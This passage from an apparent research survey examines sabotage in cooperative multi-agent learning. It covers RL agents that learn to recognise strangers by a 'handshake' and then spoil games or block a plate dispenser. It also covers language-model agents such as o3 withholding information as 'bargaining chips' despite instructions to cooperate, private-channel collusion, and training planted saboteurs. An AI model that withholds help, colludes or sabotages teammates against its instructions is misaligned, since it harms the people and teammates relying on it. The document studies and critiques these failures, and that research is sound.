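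Computing a difference reward usually requires a simulator, and Foerster and colleagues note that it's often unclear what the default action should be. Their own method, COMA, avoids both problems by training a second network, the critic, to estimate the return Q(s, a) that follows a joint action. It then compares what an agent did with the average over everything its policy might have done:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′) Q(s, (aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ))

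where the sum runs over agent i's possible actions aᵢ′. Suppose the cook is at the shared pot and the partner adds the wrong ingredient 10% of the time. The average is then 8.7 soups. The wrong ingredient scores 6 − 8.7 = −2.7 and the right one 9 − 8.7 = +0.3, so the partner receives a clear signal that does not depend on random changes in what the cook does. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game *StarCraft*, where each agent controlled one unit and saw only what was near it. Average performance was significantly better than with the other methods of the same kind that they tried.

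The critic works only during training. Once the agents are in use, anyone investigating why the team did badly has only the score, unless they have recorded more. Gross and colleagues face the same limitation in their tests, where the total reward shows that an episode went badly but not whether the agents made incompatible choices or one of them played poorly.

Even with complete information, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, three agents together move 36 pallets. The team would move 16 without the first agent, 16 without the second, and 26 without the third. The agents' difference rewards are therefore 20, 20 and 10, for a total of 50. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble, gives them 14.67, 14.67 and 6.67, for a total of 36.

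Poor credit assignment can also let a harmful habit persist through training. If the partner spoils the shared pot and the score falls, the cook can raise the score by moving to its private pot, but this removes the partner's main incentive to stop spoiling the shared one.

### After training ends

A reward shapes agents' behaviour only while they are learning from it. After training, their policies are usually fixed, so a lower score doesn't change them. Suppose a faulty sensor then causes the partner to add the wrong ingredient half the time. The shared pot now yields 7.5 soups on average, and the cook would do better with its private pot. But if the cook learned to use the shared pot and never learned to react to a faulty partner, it will keep using the shared pot.

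An intruder who takes control of the partner isn't trying to earn the team's reward and can add the wrong ingredient every time, which leaves the team with six soups.

A new goal can have the same effect without a fault or an intruder. Qu and colleagues study agents that share a reward but also pay for their own effort:

uᵢ = R − cᵢ

where uᵢ is what agent i tries to maximise, R is the shared reward and cᵢ is the cost of its own action. Suppose the partner acquires such a cost after training, perhaps because the right ingredient is now further away, and goes on learning. While the cook uses the shared pot, adding the wrong ingredient loses three soups, so the partner will choose it only if the right one costs more than three soups' worth of extra effort. While the cook uses its private pot, any extra effort at all is enough. The shared reward still discourages sabotage in the first case,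 and how well it does so depends on how much the partner has to gain.

### Would better optimisation close the gaps?

Better algorithms and more computing power might remove these shortcomings of present-day training. To see whether that would rule sabotage out, suppose that an optimiser always finds the policies with the highest J.

Such an optimiser would not settle for a worse equilibrium when a better one exists. In the kitchen it would choose the shared pot and the right ingredient, which earns 9 rather than 8. But it could not choose between equally good equilibria, so agents from separately trained teams might still clash, as they did in the lever game. It would also make credit assignment unnecessary during training, since that is only a means of finding better policies. People would still need a way to trace a failure after training.

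The other three gaps would remain. An agent would be certain to depend on its partner, because the policies with the highest J rely on the partner. Behaviour in unvisited states would stay undetermined, since it has no effect on J. Optimisation beforehand also cannot make a partner follow its policy after it breaks down or is taken over.

The experiment by Gessler and colleagues supports this for unvisited states. Their agents trained for the same number of steps with and without the extra starting states, so cross-play improved because of the wider range of situations, not longer training. The objection still partly applies, because self-play scores in Counter Circuit also rose, from 163 to 184, so ordinary training had evidently not found the best policies.

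More optimisation helps with the remaining gaps only if researchers also change what the agents optimise or the situations they train in. For example, if the partner added the wrong ingredient in 40% of training episodes, the shared pot would average 7.8 soups, so an ordinary optimiser would choose the private pot. The cook would then be safe from a bad partner, but the team would make one fewer soup whenever the partner was reliable.

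## Can training teach an agent to sabotage its partner?

Training can teach an agent to sabotage its partner, and researchers discovered this while trying to make agents better teammates. An agent trained only in self-play knows how to work with one partner. To produce an agent that can work with others, researchers build a pool of simulated partners and then train a new agent as the best response to the whole pool, as *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes.

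How well the new agent adapts depends on how varied the pool is. Fictitious Co-Play, a well-known method, trains several pairs from different random starting points and keeps copies from the start, middle and end of training, so the pool contains beginners as well as experts. But different starting points don't guarantee different habits. In *PopGen* (2026), the pools from this method and from plain self-play consisted mostly of cooks that fetched onions, and agents trained with those pools scored zero with the worst of their new partners.

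### Penalising success with strangers

One way to enforce variety is to reward agents for choosing different actions in the same situation. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) explain why this often fails. Two cooks who walk to the same pot by different routes count as different, although either could replace the other without loss. In *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023) looked instead at whether agents can work together. They show that policies that can't coordinate are dissimilar, so an agent that can't coordinate with any agent already in the pool must have learned something new.

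Their method, LIPO, trains a policy π_A to maximise

J(π_A) − λ max over π_B of XP(π_A, π_B)

Here J is the self-play score and XP is the cross-play score. The maximum selects the member of the pool with which π_A scores highest, and λ sets how heavily that score counts against π_A. Researchers call this approach cross-play minimisation.

The game's reward stays shared, so if π_A makes a soup with a stranger, both cooks still receive 20 points. But the training algorithm multiplies the reward from that episode by −λ before it updates π_A, so a soup made with the usual partner counts as a gain and the same soup made with a stranger counts as a loss. The argument that no agent would spoil its own score depends on agents learning from the shared reward, whereas π_A learns from a reward whose sign depends on its partner.

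Suppose λ is 0.25 and the pool already holds one cook. A second cook that learns the same routine makes nine soups with its own partner and nine with the first cook, for a value of 9 − 2.25 = 6.75. A cook with a truly different routine, which is what the researchers want, might make eight soups with its partner and two with the first cook, for a value of 8 − 0.5 = 7.5. But a cook that keeps the original routine and stops all work when it meets a stranger gets 9 − 0 = 9. Sabotage therefore has the highest value if the cook can recognise a stranger.

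LIPO does produce variety. In a kitchen with several recipes, one run produced eight agents whose preferences ranged from chopped onion to tomato and carrot salad, although two preferences each appeared twice. Charakorn and colleagues warned that their agents have an incentive to act adversarially toward agents that behave differently, and might be unsuitable for working with people. They expected an adaptive agent trained with such partners to learn instead to go along with whatever its partner was doing.

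### The handshake

Sarkar and colleagues describe an opening move, which they call a handshake, that a cook can use to recognise a stranger. At the start of an episode, the cook puts a plate in an odd place. Its own partner has learned to pick the plate up, but a stranger ignores it and goes on fetching onions. If the plate hasn't moved, the cook spoils the game, for example by doing nothing for the rest of the episode.

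The cook needs no concept of who its partner is. Its own partner always collects the plate, so self-play doesn't determine what the cook does when a plate is left unmoved, and the cross-play penalty pushes the cook toward the worst action available in that situation. With its own partner, the cook loses only the few steps it takes to put down a plate and have it collected.

The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other hints and try to stack the cards of each colour in order, for a score of up to 25. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that doesn't fit, and losing the third ends the game with a score of zero.

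In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023), Cui, Lupu and colleagues trained agents on a simpler version of LIPO's objective. Each new agent played three quarters of its games with a copy of itself. In the rest, it played with a fixed existing agent and received its reward with the sign reversed. The researchers did three training runs against each of four existing agents. The new agents averaged about 23.9 points with their own copies and practically zero with the agents they had trained against.

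To find out why, Cui and colleagues counted how often a player played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. The new agents did this between 1.1 and 2.4 times a game, depending on the partner. An agent from ordinary cooperative training did it about 0.06 times a game when playing with itself. The new agents also caused 2.67 of the three lost lives on average. Their count was lowest, at 1.1, with a partner that prefers to hint at colours. A colour hint often doesn't show whether a card is playable, so the new agents played cards blindly in those games, and the count excludes blind plays.

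The saboteurs also harmed partners they had not trained against, playing an average of 1.57 known bad cards per game with the three other existing agents. Agents from separate runs of the same procedure also did badly with each other, averaging between 0.6 and 6.2 points. They had learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and to sabotage almost anyone else, which would probably have included human players.

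### How mixed-play removes the incentive

Cui and colleagues' own method, ADVERSITY, keeps the agent from working out who its partner is. At every step of training, it picks the partner again at random and imagines hidden cards that would fit the game so far if that partner had been playing all along. Plays of known bad cards fell to between 0.05 and 0.10 per game, about the normal rate of mistakes and risky bets. The agents still averaged only 2 to 9 points with the partners they had trained to differ from, but they caused about half of the lost lives instead of nearly all of them.

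This works because what a Hanabi player sees is consistent with many possible deals. In Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so no hidden information could explain why the usual partner would ignore a plate. Sarkar and colleagues devised mixed-play for games like Overcooked.

At the start of a mixed-play episode, the algorithm picks a random time step. Before that step, it decides separately for each seat and each step whether the new policy or an older agent from the pool will choose the action. This leaves the kitchen jumbled, perhaps with an uncollected plate in an odd place. The algorithm discards the data from this phase. From the chosen step onwards, the new policy plays both seats and learns from the rewards with their normal, positive sign.

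The complete method, called CoMeDi, maximises

J(π_A) − α XP(π_A, π_B) + β MP(π_A, π_B)

where MP is the score from the second part of the mixed-play episodes, π_B is the most compatible agent already in the pool, and α and β are weights.

An uncollected plate could now mean either that the cook is working with a stranger, where each soup counts against it, or that a mixed-play episode has just switched to self-play, where each soup counts in its favour. The cook cannot tell these situations apart, so it must act the same way in both.

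Whether sabotage still increases the objective depends on how often each situation occurs in cross-play and in mixed-play. Suppose the uncollected plate appears c times in an average cross-play episode and m times in the second part of an average mixed-play episode, and that spoiling the game would lower the score by V points in either case. Sabotage then adds αcV to the objective and subtracts βmV, so it increases the objective only if αc is greater than βm. With the weights Sarkar and colleagues used in Overcooked, α = 0.5 and β = 1, the situation must be more than twice as common in cross-play as in mixed-play.

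The method can fail if cooks can gesture or send a message without slowing their work, because they can then repeat the handshake at every step, including just after mixed-play has switched to self-play. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest removing such signals or penalizing their use. Both are difficult when agents need a chat channel to do their work.

### Results in three games

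In Blind Bandits, two players each choose left or right several times without seeing the other's choices. One way to score depends only on the first player's first move and the second player's last, so random play succeeds a quarter of the time. The other requires every move to be correct, so with three moves each, random play succeeds in one of 64 games on average. Ordinary self-play therefore learns the easier way. When Sarkar and colleagues trained a second pair with the cross-play penalty, it consistently learned the harder one. Mixed-play wasn't needed, because players can't use a handshake if they can't see each other's choices.

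Balance Beam does allow handshakes. Two players stand on a line of five spaces and move simultaneously, twice, by one or two spaces each time. They gain a point whenever they land on the same space, and they lose points for ending up apart. A player that steps off the line ends the game with a penalty. Sarkar and colleagues trained one agent normally and then a second one with different weights on mixed-play:

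| Weight β | Score with its own copy | Score with the first agent | Cross-play games in which a player steps off | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

The highest possible score is 2. Without mixed-play, the second agent scored worse even when paired with its own copy, probably because a game of two moves is too short to include a signal without losing much of the score. At β = 0.5, it played perfectly with its copy and no longer stepped off the line. At β = 1, it used the first agent's habits in about a quarter of the games, which defeats the purpose of building a varied pool.

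For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues recruited 25 people online. Each played two 40-second rounds with each of four agents in two kitchens. None of the four was itself a member of a pool. Three had learned from pools of eight agents, and the fourth came from plain self-play. The average numbers of dishes were:

| What the agent learned from | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| Pool with cross-play penalty and mixed-play | 3.68 | 4.72 |
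| Pool with cross-play penalty alone | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| Pool that rewarded different actions | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Plain self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |

The agent from the mixed-play pool did slightly better (p = 0.045) than a human expert, who averaged 3.25 dishes in Coordination Ring with a separate group of eight people. It also made 1.2 more dishes than the agent from the pool without mixed-play. Some of this advantage may reflect general skill, since the mixed-play agent made 5.36 dishes when it played with its own copy in the same kitchen, while the other agent made 3.06 with its own copy.

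Participants complained that some agents, mainly the one from plain self-play and the one from the pool that rewarded different actions, blocked their way. One person said the self-play agent stood in front of the plates with an onion in its hands. Neither agent had trained to lower anyone's score. They probably could not handle an unfamiliar situation, and a human partner had no way to tell that apart from sabotage.

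### Does mixed-play solve the problem?

Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, tested this in a world simple enough to make sabotage easy to spot. Two particles move around a bounded field with four landmarks, and they score best by meeting at a landmark and staying there. If either particle leaves the field, the episode ends. Leaving doesn't help the particles meet, so the researchers counted it as self-sabotage.

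Loo and colleagues used each method to train eight agents, either in sequence or together, and paired every agent with those before it. A particle left the field in 59% of cross-play episodes with LIPO, 9% with CoMeDi and 1.1% with their own method, XPM-Sim. These averages over the eight agents include the first, which had no predecessors and so scored zero automatically. The remaining problems were concentrated in a few agents. The first six CoMeDi agents never left the field, but the eighth did so in 57% of its episodes.

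XPM-Sim uses a simulator to continue the game from situations that agents have already reached. When an agent is playing with a stranger, the simulator can replace the stranger with a copy of the agent and play on for up to 30 steps, and the agent learns from the result as ordinary self-play. Mixed-play provides one such switch per episode and discards everything before it. XPM-Sim can start from any recorded moment, so the agent earns reward by cooperating in many more of the situations where it might sabotage a stranger.

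The comparison with CoMeDi may not be entirely fair. Loo and colleagues set the weight on mixed-play to 0.25 and the weight on the cross-play penalty to 0.5, whereas Sarkar and colleagues recommend 1 and 0.5. By the calculation above, the lower mixed-play weight makes sabotage advantageous in four times as wide a range of cases. XPM-Sim also had a lower self-play score than CoMeDi, 21.5 against 30.7, which suggests that it didn't improve on CoMeDi in every respect. The measure also doesn't detect a particle that stays inside the field but keeps away from its partner.

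When no exact simulator exists, Loo and colleagues train a neural network to predict how the game will continue. They used this version of their method in Overcooked, where the agents averaged 12.4 dishes when paired with copies of themselves and 0.4 when paired with each other. They didn't measure sabotage there because it is hard to define in a more complex game.

Some of those low cross-play scores look suspicious. In Cramped Room, the agents made 10.2 dishes with copies of themselves and 0.43 with each other, although Gessler and colleagues had found that separately trained agents do almost as well together in that kitchen as with their own copies. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, saw a similar gap there with CoMeDi, whose agents scored 220 points in self-play and 2 in cross-play. The researchers watched the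 games and saw agents standing in front of the plate dispenser so that their partners couldn't finish a dish.

They then gave CoMeDi a more obvious opportunity to sabotage. In a coin-collecting game, they deducted 0.1 points for every step either player spent in the top left corner. CoMeDi's agents learned to go there when they played with strangers.

Lauffer and colleagues also explain why hiding the partner's identity can't be a complete solution. Two players each make one choice and receive the same payoff:

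| | Y chooses C | Y chooses D | Y chooses E |
|---|---|---|---|
| X chooses A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| X chooses B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose one pair settles on A and C and another on B and E. Each pair earns 1, but a player from one pair matched with a player from the other earns 0. If the first pair's Y player switches from C to D, the payoff with its own partner falls from 1 to 0.9, and the payoff with the second pair's X player, who chooses B, falls from 0 to −1. If λ is 0.25 and only this mixed pairing counts as cross-play, the objective rises from 1 to 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15, even though D gives a lower payoff than C whatever X does.

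The players observe nothing before choosing, so they can't use a handshake to tell partners from strangers, and hiding partners' identities through mixed-play makes no difference. The Y player makes the same choice with everyone and does worse even with its own partner. Uncertainty about partners can discourage sabotage that depends on recognising a stranger, but it doesn't stop an agent from adopting a habit that lowers the reward slightly with its own partner and much more with strangers.

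Lauffer and colleagues therefore add a condition that each policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out D. To apply the condition in larger games, they give each agent a training partner and let the agent learn only to raise its score with that partner, so it never receives a reversed reward. The training partners learn to steer the agents towards policies that don't work together. In Cramped Room, the agents scored 240 points in both self-play and cross-play. This suggests that the kitchen allows few truly incompatible routines and that CoMeDi's low cross-play score there came from sabotage. The method takes about three times as long as the plain cross-play penalty, and the researchers have no proof that it always finds policies that meet the condition.

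A low score in Cramped Room still doesn't prove sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues also used their method to search for a partner that would score as low as possible with one self-play cook while still satisfying the condition. The cook's strategy relied on both players circling the room clockwise. The partner they found circled counterclockwise, an equally sensible route, and the score fell from 240 to 4.6.

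Some methods avoid penalising agents for succeeding with strangers. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) creates varied partners by penalising them for entering certain states, which pushes them to find other ways of doing the task. These agents gain nothing when a stranger fails, so they should have no reason to cause the failure. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the environment as well as the partners, both when building the pool of partners and when training an agent on it.

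It is also unclear how much a few saboteurs in the pool affect the agent that learns from it. Loo and colleagues had 40 people play with agents trained on pools from LIPO, CoMeDi and their own method, and all three agents scored similarly. This result is closer to what Charakorn and colleagues expected than to what Sarkar and colleagues found, which was that the pool without mixed-play produced a clearly weaker teammate. The training method may explain the difference. Sarkar and colleagues' agents learned partly by imitating the pool's members, so they may have copied the members' handshakes too.

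### What the objective rewarded

A developer who looked only at self-play scores could easily miss these saboteurs. In Hanabi they averaged 23.8 to 23.9 points with their own copies, compared with 23.9 to 24.2 for ADVERSITY's agents. In Cramped Room, agents trained with the plain cross-play penalty scored 240 points in self-play, the same as Lauffer and colleagues' agents. Self-play scores did show the damage in the smallest worlds, where LIPO's particles averaged 2.1 points with their own copies and CoMeDi's averaged 30.7. The Balance Beam agents also lost about a fifth of their score. Conditional sabotage is therefore nearly invisible only when a task lets agents signal to each other without losing many points.

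The agents in these experiments learned sabotage because the training objective rewarded low scores with strangers, and sabotage was an easy way to get them. Nobody told them to waste cards or block a plate dispenser. The experiments show that researchers can reward sabotage without meaning to when they only want a more varied set of partners, but they are not evidence that agents learn to sabotage when every soup adds to their reward.

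## Do language-model agents undercut teammates without being told to?

The agents in those experiments sabotaged strangers because their training objective rewarded it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put language models in a game where an agent gains nothing by harming a teammate and loses nothing by helping one. They told every agent to cooperate, yet some teams completed less than a fifth of the work they could have done.

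### A game in which help is free

Ten copies of one language model play employees of a fictional company for 20 rounds. The game has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with a different set of ten. An agent always has two open tasks, each requiring four pieces drawn at random. The chance that an agent already holds all four is less than one in 18,000, so agents need information from teammates for nearly every task.

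On its turn, an agent can send any number of messages and pieces and submit any tasks it has finished. A public directory lists which pieces each agent holds. An agent keeps a copy of any piece it sends, so it loses nothing by sharing. For each finished task, the game credits $10,000 to the agent that submits it.

The prompt gives every agent the goal of maximising "the system's overall revenue". If r is the revenue from one task and xᵢₜ is the number of tasks agent i submits in round t, the agent's own revenue and the group's revenue are

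Rᵢ = Σₜ r xᵢₜ  and  W = Σᵢ Rᵢ

Sending a teammate a piece it needs can raise W but doesn't change the sender's Rᵢ. Yadav and colleagues call this the instruction-utility gap. An agent that follows the instruction should always help, while an agent interested only in its own revenue has no direct reason to help or to refuse.

The best policy is to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Requests and replies take one round and submission happens in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A scripted team that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more than 200 because agents needed less help as copies of the pieces spread.

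The researchers ran eight models five times each. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, completing 161 tasks, or 78.9% of the scripted team's total. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50.4%, but the more capable o3 reached only 16.9%, or about 34 tasks. Longer games helped o3 a little, as it reached 15% of the ceiling in 10 rounds and about 25% in 30. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

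Across the eight models, output had a correlation of only 0.16 with general capability, as measured by a public ranking based on people's votes. By a rough calculation, a sample this small is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.6 to 0.8. The experiment therefore can't establish that more capable models cooperate less, despite the striking difference between o3 and o3-mini.

### Unwilling or unable?

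A team may do badly because its members ignore requests, or because they fail to ask for what they need and submit what they finish. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the game requests every missing piece from the agents that hold it, and the agents decide whether to reply. In the other, the game truthfully answers every request, and the agents only have to ask and submit. The figures below are percentages of the scripted team's output:

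| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

When the game supplied the replies, o3 reached 94.9%, so it could request pieces and submit tasks. When the game supplied the requests and o3 had to reply, it reached 15.2%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini failed mainly because they withheld or delayed information. Gemini-2.5-Flash shared information readily but was poor at requesting pieces and submitting tasks.

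The version with automated requests tests more than willingness to help, because agents must still submit their own tasks. In that version, o3 submitted only 42.6% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, compared with 100% when replies were automated. Leaving a finished task unsubmitted benefits nobody, including the agent itself, so unwillingness to help can't explain that part of the loss.

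The results for o3-mini are even harder to explain as unwillingness. When it made its own requests, its agents answered 94.6% of them. Automating the requests should have made cooperation easier, but output fell by about two thirds. A model unwilling to share would have refused in both versions. The constant automatic requests may have distracted o3-mini from its other work, although the experiment doesn't test this.

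### What the agents wrote

In every round, each agent had to explain its strategy in a "private thoughts" field that its teammates could not see. Yadav and colleagues collected 8,807 of these entries from 45 runs and sorted them by keyword. They counted an entry as "hard defection" if it mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They left out vaguer phrases such as "wait for", which might only mean the agent was expecting a reply.

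By this count, 39.3% of o3's entries contained hard defection, compared with 8.1% for GPT-5-mini and none for Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The searches also found 373 instances of bargaining language in o3's entries. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The game has no market, and trading makes everyone slower. Two agents that could both finish by sending at once get nothing while each waits for the other to send first.

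Bargaining could still benefit an individual agent if its teammates also bargain. Sending a piece doesn't directly change the sender's revenue, but an agent that has given everything away has nothing left to trade with a teammate that demands something in return. Since all ten agents were copies of one model, they could have shared a tendency to bargain, and each agent's bargaining could have given the others more reason to do the same.

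Yadav and colleagues warn that these entries may be rationalisations of an agent's choices rather than the cause of them, but still consider the patterns consistent enough to show deliberate withholding. That is plausible for o3, but the entries do not support the same conclusion about o3-mini. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's entries contained hard defection, even though the runs they came from averaged just 27 tasks.

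Some of o3's withholding may also have come from a mistaken belief that it would lose whatever it sent. In one entry, it planned to wait for replies before sending anything, "so I can retain what I need". Senders always keep a copy, but the prompt, which the paper prints in full, calls sending a "transfer" and doesn't mention the copy. An agent could discover this after sending something by noticing that its list of holdings had not shrunk. Rerunning the task with a sentence in the prompt explaining that senders keep a copy would show how much of the withholding depended on this misunderstanding.

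### A protocol, a bonus and hidden scores

The researchers then tried three remedies. The first was an explicit protocol, which told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks at once. The second paid the sender a bonus of $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The third hid the board showing each agent's revenue, along with public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts. The changes in completed tasks were:

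| Model | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |

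The bonus raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, still less than half the ceiling. Yadav and colleagues see this as evidence that o3 had lacked an individual reason to help. But the share of requests o3 answered rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%, while the share of finished tasks it submitted rose from 44.6% to 77.4%, even though the bonus did not reward submitting. The protocol almost doubled o3's output, but o3 did not answer a larger share of requests (56.5%).

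The reply rate alone doesn't measure how much damage withholding did, because an agent may ask several holders for the same piece and need only one reply. With the protocol, DeepSeek-R1 answered 56.9% of requests and still completed 166 tasks.

Most of the weaker teams did better when agents couldn't see each other's revenue, which fits the researchers' suggestion that seeing it encourages competition. But the remedy changed three things at once, so hiding revenue may not have caused the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in score could be due to chance, since the error ranges for its two scores overlap.

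### Does withholding count as sabotage?

Yadav and colleagues call this behaviour "sabotaging", and there is a case for the word. All the agents were told to pursue the same goal, and none gained directly by withholding pieces. In Nakamura and colleagues' terms, the instructions gave a hidden objective no weight, but o3 behaved as if that objective had some weight. Withholding a piece can also do serious damage, because early in the game each piece has only one holder, who can block every task that needs it.

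The agents, however, had a shared instruction and separate earnings rather than a shared reward, and a board let them compare themselves with their colleagues. This is closer to the workplaces Lazear described than to Li and Dennis's kitchen, where both cooks receive the same 20 points. The researchers also didn't use W or Rᵢ to train the models. The experiment shows how models trained elsewhere behave when helping serves the instruction but doesn't affect their own score. It can't show what they would learn from a reward that all of them received equally.

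Withholding a piece is also an omission. The piece still exists, so the teammate can ask again or find another holder. An agent that never replies does its teammates no more harm than if it and its pieces were missing. But a cook that puts a tomato into onion soup destroys work others have already done, and can leave the team worse off than if it had stayed away.

Like the harmful habits discussed earlier, withholding is part of the agents' trained policy, so it needs a different baseline. Measured against a team that follows its instructions, o3's withholding counts as unprompted harm to teammates, though it is milder than the wrong-ingredient case.

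The game did offer a closer equivalent to the wrong ingredient. Agents had to enter the value of each piece they sent, and the prompt told them they could enter a false one. A task completed with a false value earned half as much, and the recipient bore the loss.

Yadav and colleagues don't report how often agents sent false values. In their example of an agent's mid-game view, one teammate sends a sales figure as 71, another sends the same figure as 66, and a third publicly warns about "degraded information". They don't name the model behind the example, and a copying mistake would look the same as a deliberate falsehood. A count of false values that separated mistakes from deliberate changes would be better evidence of sabotage than any of the withholding figures.

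### Newer models and the helper's own payoff

No one appears to have published a rerun of this experiment with newer models by December 2026. The nearest test is Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, which varied how much the helper itself gained or lost. In that game, an agent can either answer an easy question for 0.35 points or pay a cost k to uncover a danger that threatens its partner's decision. If it uncovers the danger, the team earns 1 point, of which the helper receives a share α. The helper's net gain from helping is therefore

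m = α − 0.35 − k

With an even split (α = 0.5), helping pays only if k is below 0.15, although it benefits the team at much higher costs. Malenfant scripted the partner to respond correctly, so the result depended only on the tested model's choice. Three models changed their behaviour sharply around m = 0:

| Model | Helped when it lost 0.05 | Helped when it neither gained nor lost | Helped when it gained 0.05 |
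|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

The middle column comes closest to the situation Yadav and colleagues studied, since helping leaves the agent's own payoff unchanged. Opus 4.8 always helped there, and Nemotron almost never did. The outer columns show that even a small private gain can determine whether a model helps, much as the sharing bonus did for o3. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 helped more than half the time under every combination of share and cost, and Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping reduced its own payoff.

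None of this is sabotage, because Malenfant gave the agents an explicit private payoff that favoured refusing to help at a loss. In another part of the study, whole teams played the game without scripted partners, and a team succeeded only if every member made the right final choice. Opus 4.8 paid to help in 90% of its opportunities in teams of two, but in only 14.7% in teams of ten. Sol still helped in 96% of its opportunities in the larger teams. Opus may have helped less because one agent's help is wasted if anyone else fails, which is more likely in a larger team.

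*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the idea that agents are unwilling to cooperate. The study tested 11 models on 32 tasks. It gave each of two copies of a model half of a puzzle, then compared their joint score with that of a single copy that saw the whole puzzle. Each pair gave one answer and received one score, with no individual earnings, so neither agent could do well at the other's expense.

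The weakest models succeeded roughly half as often in pairs as they did alone, and this loss shrank steadily as capability rose. When pairs failed, the agents had often invented facts, not asked for what their partner knew, or accepted an answer without checking it. Adding instructions against these mistakes recovered a substantial part of the loss. Sun and colleagues' setup is closer to a shared reward, and their results suggest that poor teamwork there comes largely from poor communication, which better models partly overcome.

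### Ruined work and private channels

Agents on programming teams sometimes damage their teammates' work through their actions, not only by failing to act. *CooperBench* (2026) assigns each agent a different feature to add to the same code. Agents broke explicit promises to their partners and overwrote their partners' changes, believing that the two versions would merge cleanly. The result can be as destructive as deliberate sabotage, but it was an honest error because the agents expected the merge to work.

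*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains such conflicts by comparing the agents to networked computers. Each agent sees only part of the current state, and when several work at once, one may act on outdated information and overwrite another's progress. On this account, conflicts can arise without ill will, even among agents that fully share a goal.

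Nakamura and colleagues looked for behavior closer to disloyalty by giving two randomly chosen members of a cooperative team a private channel, without suggesting that they use it against the others. Across 19 models, a language model acting as judge rated the agents' conversations as more collusive when the pair had the channel, by an average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5.

The private channel had no detectable effect on whether the pair's actions gave them an advantage over the rest of the team. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as chance would produce. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, had a significant advantage in a larger follow-up of 50 paired runs, but the researchers had chosen it because its earlier result was high. In one message they print as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent proposes dividing up tasks to avoid duplicates, which would be ordinary teamwork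 on a public channel.

There appears to be no published study in which language-model agents deliberately spoiled a teammate's work unless researchers had instructed them to. By contrast, *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that agents with separate goals often did each other unrequested favours, some of which harmed third parties.

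## How far does one planted saboteur pull a team down?

The evidence on how much damage a saboteur does comes from experiments in which researchers take over one team member, corrupt its output, or tell it to make the team fail. They then compare the team's score with and without the change. Some teams are barely affected, while others go from winning nearly every game to losing all of them.

### Training a saboteur against a fixed team

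For game-playing agents, researchers usually begin with a team that has finished training. They freeze every policy except that of one agent, j, and train j on the negative of the team's reward. It then looks for the policy

πⱼ ∈ argmin J(πⱼ′, π₋ⱼ)

where πⱼ′ ranges over the policies j could adopt, and its teammates' policies π₋ⱼ stay fixed. This is a best response with the sign reversed. Because the teammates no longer learn, they are simply part of j's environment, and any method for training a single agent will do.

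A saboteur trained this way can misbehave for a whole episode, whereas adversarial power measures one-step deviations. Training may miss the most harmful policy, so the measured loss is a lower bound on the harm a saboteur could do to that particular team. Teammates that kept learning might lose less.

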